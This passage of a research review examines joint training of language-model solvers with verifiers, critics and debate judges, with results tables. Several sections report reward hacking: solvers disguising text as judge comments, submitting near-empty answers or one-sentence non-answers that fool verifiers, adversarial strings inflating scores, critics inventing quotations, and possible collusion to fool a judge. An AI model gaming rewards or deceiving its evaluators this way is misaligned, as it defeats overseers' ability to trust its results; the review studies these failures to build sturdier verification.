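The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the second and third rows are almost bound to match. The experiment shows that a model can learn to rewrite solutions without changing their answers. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check, and offer only sample texts, which became shorter and more structured. The gap between this method and the ordinary game may also be exaggerated. Kim and Lee point out that their version of that game gave the solver no room to reason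 before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of the solver's low accuracy.

The translator also changes what the verifier checks. A good translation can prove that $75 is the right price for the jacket even if the solver got that figure from the false "$25 off" rule. This is fine for someone who only needs the answer, but it would hide the faulty reasoning from anyone studying how the solver works.

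### A critic that has to name the flaw

The games in Kirchner et al. and in Kim and Lee need an answer key against which any solution can be marked right or wrong. A biography has no single right answer, and a program may have countless inputs on which it could fail. Checking a whole biography or program is laborious or impossible, but checking one specific claim may be easy.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, use this difference in a method whose full name is reinforcement learning with adversarial critic. The solver writes an answer, and a critic reads it and names one thing that is probably wrong, such as a date in a biography or an input that will break a program. An outside validator then tests that one point. If the flaw is real, the critic gets 1 and the solver 0. Otherwise the solver gets 1 and the critic 0. The objective is

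max over solvers, min over critics, of E[R(s, a, c)],

where R is 1 if answer a to prompt s meets requirement c, and 0 if it doesn't. An answer meets every requirement exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail. A perfect critic would therefore make a single check as good as checking everything. With a real critic, a flawed answer gets full reward whenever the critic names the wrong flaw.

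For biographies, the validator was FactScore, which checks individual claims against Wikipedia. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write biographies of 120 people and tested it on 50 others. In eight-sentence biographies, RLAC raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%, using 77,000 checks. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% with 439,000 checks, and training on the scores of a fixed reward model reached 72.3%.

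Wu and colleagues also tried RLAC with a critic that was not trained and with a validator that gave random verdicts. The table shows the average number of facts per biography for the smaller Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic trained as opponent | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
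| Trained critic, random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

Training with the fixed critic gave a slightly higher share of correct facts, but this was because the solver wrote less. With the trained critic, the solver produced more correct facts than it had before training, which seems the better result for most readers. Training with random verdicts did not help. RLAC therefore needs a validator that is reliable on single, clearly stated claims, though the validator never has to judge a whole answer.

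The programming results are similar but less impressive. Trained on 2,000 problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct improved from an average of 55.1% to 56.6% over several benchmarks. A solver rewarded by a standard set of tests, with about 22,000 problems available, reached 55.9%. As the solver trained, the share of a fixed critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. This is good evidence that a fixed critic becomes less effective at finding errors as the solver trains. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, the difference was only two problems (93.3% against 92.1%).

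### A critic arguing before a fixed judge

Where no validator can settle even a single claim, a language model might have to decide who is right. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this arrangement on maths problems, where they could use an answer key to measure accuracy without letting it influence training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published the results in August 2026. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgements supply the reward.)

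The solver writes a solution, and a critic argues that it is wrong. A judge reads both and decides whether the solver's final answer is correct. The judge gives eight independent verdicts, and each side's reward is the share in its favour, so if six favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The solver and critic are the same model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, given different prompts. The judge is the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and its weights never change. It solves 66.7% of the held-out problems itself, slightly more than the solver does before training, but the solver soon overtakes it.

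The baseline uses the same solver and judge but has no critic, so the judge decides from the solution alone. A third run rewards the solver using the answer key, which gives a rough upper limit on accuracy. Accuracy is the share of held-out problems with the right final answer.

| Training | Peak accuracy (%) | Reward as training continues | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 | Keeps rising | Falls |
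| Judge with critic | 74.7 | Rises less | Roughly steady |
| Answer key | 77.3 | Measures accuracy directly | Roughly steady |

With the judge alone, the solver learned to disguise its text as comments from the judge or the critic, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less related to the truth. With a critic, the verdicts' accuracy held roughly steady for much longer. Training with a critic also reached a higher peak, closing about 45% of the gap to the answer key, but the steadiness matters more in practice because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

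Kenton and colleagues compared three baseline runs with four debate runs, and put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%. They say this estimate is overconfident because it treats several solutions to one problem as independent. Debate also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so part of debate's steadiness may come from smaller updates. A baseline with the same lower learning rate would help separate the effect of debate from that of the learning rate.

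How much the critic helps depends on the judge. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, debate with one critique became less robust. Letting the solver reply to the critic brought accuracy nearly back to its level with the normal judge, but a reply gave no advantage when the judge was normal.

The critic can also win by fooling the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques became much longer and it won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though they also stop a critic from explaining a complicated error. Even then, the critic sometimes complained about trivial ambiguities in the problem. It also invented quotations from the solver when the weakened judge was used.

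Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue in a blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that a dishonest critic is tolerable. Developers keep only the solver's first response after training, so the critic matters only for its effect on that response. This is reasonable as long as false criticism doesn't sway the judge too often. When it does, the solver loses reward for correct solutions, and in the runs without a word limit the solver's accuracy collapsed. So the judge can be worse at maths than the solver, but true objections have to persuade it more reliably than false ones.

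That may be the hardest requirement to meet. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the solver fixed and used the answer key to reward the critic. The critic learned reasonably well to say whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly when it had to persuade the judge of the right verdict. It could apparently detect many errors that it couldn't get the judge to accept. If an answer key is available, it therefore seems better to use it to train the critic as an ordinary verifier.

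### Why training may miss the equilibrium

The theory behind these games describes the equilibrium that perfect players would reach. Gradient training, which changes the weights in small steps, may settle somewhere else. For the verifier-first game, Anil and colleagues proved convergence only from starting points close to the equilibrium, and only in a toy problem with a one-bit input.

Kirchner and colleagues also prove that every equilibrium of their game is sound and complete. The proof assumes that the solver can produce any solution to any problem, and that every solution that fits the solver's role gets a higher reward than every solution that doesn't. Their simpler reward rule meets the second condition but trained badly, while the rule they preferred violates it. The theorem therefore can't explain why the method worked, though it may have inspired it.

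Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report a clearer failure with prover-estimator debate. In this method, a solver breaks a claim into smaller claims, and a second model, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The solver then picks the claim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and the process repeats until an outside model can check what remains. In theory, a solver can't gain by hiding an error among complicated claims if the estimator's probabilities are accurate. Guan and Hou trained small models, beginning with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on questions about long passages. Either the solver exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or the two models settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing useful.

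Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives don't carry over to gradient training, and that small models are not the only reason. The second claim is hard to support with such small models, which may be unable to break down an argument about a text of several thousand words. Their training also treated the solver as the player that moves first. In the simpler game of Anil and colleagues, that order rewards uninformative messages, but prover-estimator debate has different rewards, so the same argument may not apply.

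Kenton and colleagues checked their run for cycles by playing solvers from some stages of training against critics from others. In a cycle, a later solver might beat the current critic but lose to an older one. They found no clear cycles. The critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training and the solver at about 40%. Accuracy was still below the level reached with the answer key, so the solver was getting problems wrong that the same model could learn to solve.

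The equilibrium arguments also assume that each player tries to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge, in which case debate gives no reliable signal. They expect this to be less of a problem when debate training starts early, before a model has any tendency to collude. As a mild test, Kenton and colleagues prompted the solver to give wrong answers, and training against the judge soon overrode the instruction. A prompt is much easier to override than a goal learned in earlier training, and they left testing such a goal for future work.

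## Whether joint training makes solvers more accurate

Papers on joint training often report a single accuracy figure for the whole system, but that figure can rise for three reasons. Training on verification may make the solver's first attempt more accurate, the verifier may get better at choosing among several attempts, or the verifier's scores may become a better reward for training the solver. One of these improvements can occur without the others. For example, a verifier that can pick the $75 solution out of four attempts at the jacket problem doesn't help someone who samples only one attempt.

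### What a fair comparison requires

The natural baseline is the same solver trained with plain RLVR. Joint training can beat it just by using more computation, since the verdicts take time to write and to train on. Giving both methods the same number of training steps doesn't fix this if one method's steps take longer. *VERPO* (2026), which proposes a different training method, makes a better comparison by matching GPU-hours. It used the average time per step to calculate the GPU-hours for 200 baseline steps, then compared every method at the checkpoint nearest that total. The new method completed only 94 steps on average but reached 50.3%, against 47.9% for GRPO.

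Two runs of the same method also give different results. *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five times with plain GRPO, and average accuracy was 39.2% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. *SD-Search* (2026) found a standard deviation of 0.8 points over five runs of Qwen2.5-3B on question answering. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the difference between two runs has one of about 1.0, so a gain of less than 2 points could easily be chance. Many papers sample 10 or 16 answers to each test question, which measures one trained model more precisely but doesn't show how much a second training run would differ.

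The choice of model also matters. *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites experiments in which training with random or incorrect rewards considerably raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math models, but not that of Llama or OLMo models. If a Qwen model can improve when trained with random rewards, any improvement after adding a checking task may have little to do with learning to check. Training with random labels for the checking task would test this.

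The four studies this section examines most closely fall short of these standards. All four train Qwen models, or models built on Qwen, with at most 7 billion parameters, and none reports several training runs of the same method.

### Practice at checking and the first attempt

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, from February 2026, trained some models only to solve problems and others only to judge their own solutions. Training to judge followed the usual method for a single model, except that solving earned no reward. In each step, the model wrote 8 solutions to each of 128 problems. The method dropped problems the model never solved correctly and selected 128 solutions, half of them correct. The model then judged each selected solution 8 times.

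The paper also tested three ways of combining the tasks: both in every update, 400 steps of checking followed by 600 of solving, and alternating phases of checking and solving. The table shows average percentage accuracy on six maths benchmarks, with one attempt per problem, after 1,000 training steps on the same set of about 17,000 competition problems.

| Qwen2.5-Instruct | Solving only | Checking only | Both in every update | Checking, then solving | Alternating |
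|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 21.6 | 22.7 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 29.4 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 38.7 | 40.3 |

Alternating training beat training on solving alone at every model size, by 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points. Only the smallest model's gain exceeds the 2 points that chance could easily produce, and three quarters of that gain came from the small competition sets AMC and AIME. The same model gained half a point on the 500 MATH problems.

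Surprisingly, the models in the "checking only" column did about as well as the ones rewarded for solving. But the comparison leaves out the untrained models, so we can't tell whether checking practice taught the models a great deal about solving or both methods achieved little. A separate experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, using majority voting, did include the untrained model. Plain RLVR improved on it by 2.0 points on MATH, 1.0 on OlympiadBench and 1.5 on Minerva, but did worse on AIME 2025. Checking practice improved on it by 3.0, 3.4 and 1.9 points, and matched it on AIME 2025. So checking practice seemed to help, but plain RLVR was a weak baseline.

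The paper used the same training settings for every method, and a result from Meta suggests that those settings may not have suited plain RLVR. In *From Solving to Verifying*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Qwen2.5-3B with plain GRPO on 6,000 problems from the same collection, and it reached 63.4% on MATH. The 3-billion-parameter model trained only on solving in the February study reached 59.6% on the 500-problem subset, although it was already instruction-tuned and could write much longer answers. The test conditions differed, so this comparison is only tentative evidence.

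Checking practice also led to much shorter solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1,152 tokens, compared with 4,458 after training on solving. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* attributes this to the model detecting its errors sooner and producing less useless rechecking. In an experiment that supports this explanation, GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, and models had to continue from them. The model with checking practice recovered far more often than the untrained model, while training on solving helped only slightly.

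Training on solving may simply have lengthened the solutions, and on some tests the longer solutions were more accurate. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on solving scored 18.1% on AIME 2025 and 65.3% on AMC, while the one trained on checking scored 11.7% and 59.7%.

### Whether solving practice improves checking

The same paper argues that training a model to check solutions also makes it better at solving problems, but not the reverse. In the test of the reverse, each model judged a fixed set of solutions written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

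| Qwen2.5-Instruct | Untrained | Trained on solving | Trained on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

The claim holds for the two smaller models. For the largest model, training on solving improved the verdicts by 4.4 points and training on checking improved them by 5.0 points, so training on either task helped with the other.

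Wang and colleagues appear to have found much stronger transfer from solving to checking. Plain GRPO raised the accuracy of their model's verdicts from 16.2% to 32.9%. Their method, GRPO-Verif, which adds a verification term with a weight of 0.2 to the GRPO loss, raised it to 37.1%. In GRPO-Verif, the model writes one verdict on each of its 8 solutions to a problem, and each verdict earns 1 if right, −1 if wrong and −1.5 if missing.

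These figures are low for a question with two possible answers. If the models judged their own solutions, as they did in training, approving every solution would have scored 38.5% and rejecting every solution 61.5%. The untrained model scored 16.2%, probably because it often gave no valid verdict. Plain GRPO may therefore have improved verdict accuracy by teaching the model to answer in the right format and to solve more problems, since a model that approves everything is right more often when more of its solutions are correct. Nearly all of GRPO-Verif's further gain came from AMC, where verdict accuracy rose from 25% to 40%, a difference of six problems out of 40.

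GRPO-Verif averaged 38.5% accuracy on first attempts across four benchmarks, compared with 38.4% for plain GRPO. The verification term had almost no effect on accuracy, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it made training slower and require more compute.

In *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report better results. Their training batches mixed ordinary problems with requests to judge solutions that the model had written within the last 60 steps. Verdicts needed only 24% to 35% as many tokens as solutions, so a step took about as much compute as in plain GRPO. After joint training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 43.8% first-attempt accuracy over five maths benchmarks, compared with 43.0% after plain GRPO. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 56.6%, compared with 52.9%.

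The second gain is the largest in these studies, but part of it may come from a weak baseline. Another team had trained DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview from the same starting model by plain reinforcement learning. It averaged 54.4% on the same tests, which reduces the gain from 3.7 points to 2.3. On AIME 2025 and AMC, the two models score almost the same.

Liu and colleagues improved solving accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 points with RISE, but RL^V lost a lot of solving accuracy under GRPO when the checking task had a high weight. Training on checking therefore seems to help first attempts a little when developers balance the two tasks well. The gains are mostly too small to distinguish from variation between runs, though the fact that most of the differences are improvements is some evidence of a real effect.

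### Choosing among several attempts

Zhang and colleagues were mainly interested in how to select among a solver's solutions. They observed that a general reward model often does no better at this than majority voting when the solver is specialised. They attribute this to a mismatch in distribution. Reinforcement learning pushes the solver towards a narrow style of solution, but the reward model was trained on other models' solutions, so it can't identify which of the solver's are right. A solver that learns to check its own current solutions shouldn't have this problem.

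Their reward for verdicts depends on how hard the problem is. If G_c of a problem's G solutions are correct and G_i are wrong, approving a correct solution earns 2G_i/G and rejecting a wrong one earns 2G_c/G. Wrong verdicts earn nothing. With 6 correct solutions out of 8, each correct approval earns 0.5 and each correct rejection earns 1.5. Approving all 8 then earns 3, as does rejecting all 8, while judging every solution correctly earns 6. The rule removes the advantage of always giving the more common verdict.

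The table compares ways of choosing among 16 solutions from the jointly trained solver. Each figure is the average accuracy over the same five benchmarks. The general reward model is an 8-billion-parameter step verifier built on Llama.

| Solver | Majority vote | Votes weighted by own verdicts | Best-of-16 with general reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 62.9 | 66.4 | 58.6 |

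The general reward model did worse than majority voting for both solvers, which fits the mismatch argument. But the methods in the last two columns also use scores differently. The solver's verdicts adjust a vote, while in best-of-16 a single false positive can decide the answer. A fair test would also have used the reward model's scores to weight votes.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the correlation between the reward model's scores and actual correctness on MATH. It was 0.449 for solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.423 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and 0.375 for their own solver. A more accurate solver can lower this correlation without any mismatch between the reward model and the solver, because its solutions vary less in correctness. Suppose a reward model's scores have the same spread for correct and wrong solutions, and the gap between the two averages is fixed. If the correlation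 is 0.449 for a solver that is right half the time, it drops to about 0.35 for one that is right 84% of the time, roughly the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' solver. The correlations alone therefore don't establish a mismatch, but it may still be real. Other experiments support it, since verifiers in both RISE and PRIME did better when they trained on the current solver's outputs.

The smaller solver's gain of 3.4 points over majority voting is also strange, because the model's verdicts on its solutions could only break ties between answers. Each solution's vote counts as 1 + αs, where s is the probability of "Yes" when the model judges that solution. For this solver α was 0.1, so each vote counted as between 1 and 1.1. Among 16 solutions, an answer that trails the leader can have at most 7 votes, which count as no more than 7.7, while the leader would then have at least 8.

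Breaking ties seems a small role for such a large gain. Setting α to 0.03 would break ties the same way, so accuracy on the same solutions should be identical. The paper reports 92.6% on MATH with 0.03 and 93.6% with 0.1. If the experiments used the published formula, the one-point difference must come from something else, most likely a new set of sampled solutions.

The larger solver used an α of 1, which lets the verdicts overturn a majority. It gained 0.8 points, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 21.7% to 19.0%.

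The models' verdicts on their own solutions were also at best slightly more accurate than giving every solution the same verdict. The larger model judged 87.2% of its MATH solutions correctly, while approving all of them would have scored about 84%. The smaller model judged 56.7% of its AIME 2024 solutions correctly, while rejecting all of them would have scored about 57%.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* includes a control in which each version of its 1.5-billion-parameter model adds its own verdicts to a majority vote. For the model trained only to solve, this lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH and 2.2 on Minerva, and raised it by 0.2 on OlympiadBench. For the model trained to check, it raised accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH and 1.4 on OlympiadBench, and made no difference on Minerva.

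Larger gains have come from RL^V with hundreds of samples and from methods that compare programs in pairs or write tests for them. In each case, a model trained on its own solutions was better at choosing among solutions than a model without that training.

### Whether an updated verifier gives a better reward

A verifier that is better at selection isn't necessarily a better source of reward. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested the same deliberately flawed verifiers in both uses, with a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. In one test of training, it reversed a random 10% of the verdicts. A correct solution then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.8. But the two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain from accurate rewards. (They ended at 42.1% and 45.9% accuracy, which again shows how much single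 runs can differ.)

Random verifier errors do little damage because the solver can't learn to cause them. Updating the verifier matters more when its errors are consistent, like those that ruined Hong and colleagues' runs with a fixed verifier.

*DCRL* (Sun, Li and colleagues, September 2026) compared a static reward system with one that changes alongside the solver. The solver is Qwen3-4B, and the verifier starts as a copy of it. The verifier scores solutions against a written rubric with three layers. The rubric's "axioms" never change (one is that correctness matters more than style), and its "theorems" change with the subject. After every pass through the training data, the verifier rewrites the "corollaries" using the solver's recent results, and the method replaces the verifier's weights with those of the updated solver.

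The table gives pass@5, the percentage of problems that the solver gets right at least once in five attempts. "Static verifier" means that the solver is trained on scores from a Qwen3-4B model that stays fixed.

| Benchmark (test problems) | Untrained | Rule-based reward | Static verifier | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, maths (1,319) | 92.6 | 94.8 | 94.5 | 95.6 |
| AIME 2024, maths (30) | 25.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
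| AIME 2025, maths (30) | 16.7 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 36.7 |
| OlympiadBench, maths (213) | 10.7 | 13.9 | 14.3 | 21.1 |
| CodeContests, programming (1,169) | 17.3 | 26.2 | 32.6 | 36.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming (73) | 11.7 | 22.1 | 24.4 | 27.0 |
| CRUX, programming (1,598) | 58.5 | 59.5 | 68.6 | 79.1 |
| BBEH, mixed reasoning (279) | 9.0 | 31.1 | 32.3 | 35.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, academic questions (1,211) | 49.5 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 71.2 |
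| GPQA, science (198) | 48.2 | 60.8 | 64.8 | 77.3 |

DCRL beat the static verifier on all ten benchmarks, by an average of 6.5 points. On the largest test sets, gains of 10 points are too big to explain by a lucky choice of questions.

However, the comparison can't show that updating the verifier caused the gain. The static verifier had no rubric, while DCRL has one, rewrites it and also copies the solver's weights. An experiment that removed parts of DCRL replaced the rubric rewriting with a static reward model but didn't test the weight copying separately. A fixed verifier with a good rubric might have produced much of the improvement.

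The verifier also gets no training in judging solutions and only inherits what the solver learned. Sun and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that the solver and verifier stay close throughout training, and they argue that this keeps the rewards reliable. But a verifier that stays close to the solver can also share its mistakes.

The baselines are also surprisingly weak. The table's rule-based reward did worse than a static 4-billion-parameter verifier on nine of the ten benchmarks, although a program can check the answers to most of these tasks. It is therefore doubtful that the team tuned this baseline as carefully as DCRL. The untrained models scored low too. Qwen3-32B got 26.7% on AIME 2024 even with five attempts, whereas Garg and colleagues measured about 77% for the same model. A 6,000-token limit on responses probably cut off much of its reasoning. If so, a solver could improve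 a good deal just by learning to finish within the limit.

More varied answers can also raise pass@5, particularly on multiple-choice tests. GPQA questions have four options, so five independent random guesses would include the right one 76% of the time. DCRL's 77.3% could therefore reflect more varied answers instead of better knowledge of science.

Hong and colleagues, Cui and colleagues, and Liu, Ye and colleagues give stronger evidence for updating the verifier by comparing it directly with a fixed one, although Hong and colleagues' updated verifier beat a rule-based reward by only half a point. For tasks without a single right answer, *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) suggests that timing matters too. It starts updating the rubric writer when the current scores stop distinguishing between answers, and the resulting rubrics distinguished between answers better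 than those produced by switching on a fixed schedule.

### A separate verifier with fresh training data

The claim about selection has the best support of the three. Several teams, using different methods in both maths and programming, have found that a verifier selects better solutions after training on the solver's own outputs. But this is an argument for fresh training data, which a separate verifier could also use.

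None of the four main studies retrained a separate verifier on the solver's new solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* and Wang and colleagues had no separate verifier. Zhang and colleagues compared their solver's verdicts with those of a general reward model that had never trained on the solver's solutions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using the same model as solver and verifier from the effect of the verifier having seen this solver's work. Sun and colleagues used static verifiers, including three that other teams had trained for general use.

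In the closest tests from other papers, a separate verifier did better or made little difference. In Sareen and colleagues' work, a separate verifier trained on solutions saved from the joint run was about as accurate as the shared one. Wu and Raghunathan trained their solver with RLVR until it stopped improving, then trained a new verifier starting from that solver's weights. The solver had become only slightly better at checking its own work, and repeated revision was significantly more accurate with the new verifier than with self-checking.

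*Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) repeatedly refreshes its reward model during a full training run. The reward model scores the evidence that the solver extracts from long documents. Before each new round, the method fine-tunes the reward model on the scored examples that are consistent with the final outcome. A fair comparison between a refreshed separate verifier and a shared model would need several runs of each, with the same solutions, labels and GPU-hours.

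## How solvers exploit a fixed verifier

A test set measures a verifier's accuracy on solutions collected before training, but training changes which solutions the verifier has to judge. Suppose a verifier accepts a kind of nonsense that makes up one in 10,000 of a solver's answers. A test set of 1,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of containing an example, and a single example would lower the measured accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained on batches of 8,192 solutions. With batches of that size, the solver would write the nonsense about four times in every five batches, and training could then reinforce it.

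### A better verifier that failed in training

Huang and colleagues compared programs with language models for checking a solver's answer against a reference answer. The programs almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected correct ones in unexpected formats. Math-Verify, the checker used in *Cooper*, accepted about 95% of correct answers on three maths datasets, 88% on a harder one and 47% on general science questions. GPT-4o labelled which answers were correct, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 answers.

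The team had a language model recheck every answer that Math-Verify rejected, to recover the correct ones. With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second checker, a Qwen2.5-7B solver averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with Math-Verify alone.

The team then fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. This made it better at verifying answers that Math-Verify had rejected. It accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

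At each checkpoint during training, the team had the solver answer 1,000 training problems and compared the verifier's reward with GPT-4o's judgement of the results. The two stayed close for about 450 iterations. Then the verifier's reward jumped, GPT-4o's fell steeply, and the solver's benchmark accuracy collapsed. The solver had learned to submit near-empty or meaningless text where the answer should be, and the verifier accepted it even though it had the reference answer.

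The table shows percentage accuracy at each run's best checkpoint, so it understates the collapse. "General-verifier" is another team's model, also fine-tuned to check answers.

| Training data (test) | Untrained solver | Math-Verify alone | With the fine-tuned verifier | With general-verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (six maths benchmarks) | 41.0 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| Skywork-OR1 (six maths benchmarks) | 41.0 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 60.6 |
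| WebInstruct-Verified (GPQA-Diamond, science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 35.9 | 45.0 |

The fine-tuned verifier failed on all three datasets, and on the science questions the solver ended up slightly worse than before training. General-verifier, which is also fine-tuned, improved accuracy on all three, so fine-tuning a verifier doesn't always make it unusable as a reward.

A verifier can still be exploitable even if a training run shows no hacking. Huang and colleagues also tested the verifiers directly with 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answers. Several kinds fooled the original 1.5-billion-parameter model more than a fifth of the time, although no solver had exploited it in training. The team suspects the solver was too weak to find these errors. If so, the same verifier might fail with a stronger solver.

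xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, was the most robust verifier in these tests. The tricks reported in the main results fooled its 3-billion-parameter version at most about 1% of the time, and in a training run its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgement. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend verifiers that don't write out their reasoning, because a misleading answer can steer that reasoning. But one training run is limited evidence for this recommendation, and Hong and colleagues' solvers badly exploited a fixed verifier that also gave a score without a critique.

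### Training against step scores

Unlike the verifiers in those experiments, a process reward model usually has to judge the reasoning without seeing a reference answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran increasingly demanding tests on three openly released process reward models. Two were Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which estimate after each step how likely the solution is to succeed. The third was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that looks for the first wrong step. A solution's total score was its last step's score for the Skywork models and its lowest step score for the Qwen model.

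The team first edited existing solutions. Rewording a step without changing its meaning usually moved the score by less than 0.1, as it should. But pairing a solution with an unrelated question lowered the average score by only 0.20 for the larger Skywork model and 0.32 for Qwen, although a verifier that checked the reasoning would have rejected nearly all of these mismatched solutions.

Next, the team used the verifiers' gradients to search for strings of text that raise the scores of flawed solutions. A 100-token string raised the average score the small Skywork model gave to eight solutions from 0.24 to 0.95, and it worked almost as well on eight new ones. The search was much less effective against the larger Skywork model and failed completely against Qwen.

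Finally, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter solver with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using only a verifier's scores as the reward. With the small Skywork verifier, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen verifier, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The solver had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem. That sentence contains no wrong step, so the lowest step score stays high.

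Qwen's verifier had resisted the gradient search but failed fastest in training, so resistance to one kind of attack is a poor predictor of resistance to another. The low accuracy is weaker evidence, because such a small solver might have made little progress on AIME problems with any reward. A run with the answer key as the reward would have settled this. But the rising scores clearly didn't come from more correct answers.

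### Which errors a solver can use

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the harm these errors do depends more on the kind of error than on how often it occurs.

Random errors, which the solver can't learn to cause, reduce the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers from 1 to

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate,

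where a false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects. A verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones has a J of 0.7. As long as J is positive, the solver still learns, though more slowly. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* (2025), as Gupta and Joshi summarise it, a Qwen2.5-7B solver reached 72.0% on MATH when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. A Llama model in the same study collapsed when 30% were reversed, so not every solver is this tolerant.

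Other errors depend on something the solver can choose to write, and these can ruin a run at a much lower rate. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a verifier for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word. The solver's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate verifier. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing the word only half the time, the solver didn't learn to exploit it. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trick brought and how often the solver used it before training. Developers can estimate both only for errors they already know about.

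Whether a solver collapses also depends heavily on chance. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports ten training runs on MATH problems that differed only in their random seed, five of which collapsed against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts. Most of the collapsed solvers settled on empty answers within about 170 steps. If half of all runs collapse, a developer who tries only one has an even chance of wrongly concluding that the judge is safe, and one who tries three still has a one-in-eight chance of seeing no collapse.

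A larger verifier often helps. In *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026), the solver's best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. Gupta and Joshi classify the run with the smaller verifier as a plateau, in which real performance stalls while the verifier's reward keeps rising. But size alone doesn't protect a verifier from being fooled. In Huang and colleagues' direct tests, the tricks fooled a general Qwen model with 72 billion parameters 1.2% of the time on average, and a maths-specialised one of the same size 12.0% of the time.

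Wrong solutions get harder to catch as solvers improve, even when solvers use no tricks. *Variation in Verification* (2026), another paper in the review, found that a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from weak solvers but only 17% of those from strong ones. That comparison involved no reinforcement learning. The review's evidence about training is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a solver used a Qwen model.

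### What the training record cannot reveal

GPT-4o exposed the failure in Huang and colleagues' runs because it provided a second judgement of the answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, a theoretical paper by Moya, Thornley and Lin from September 2026, proves that without a second judgement, developers can't in general find the wrong answers, however closely they study the training data.

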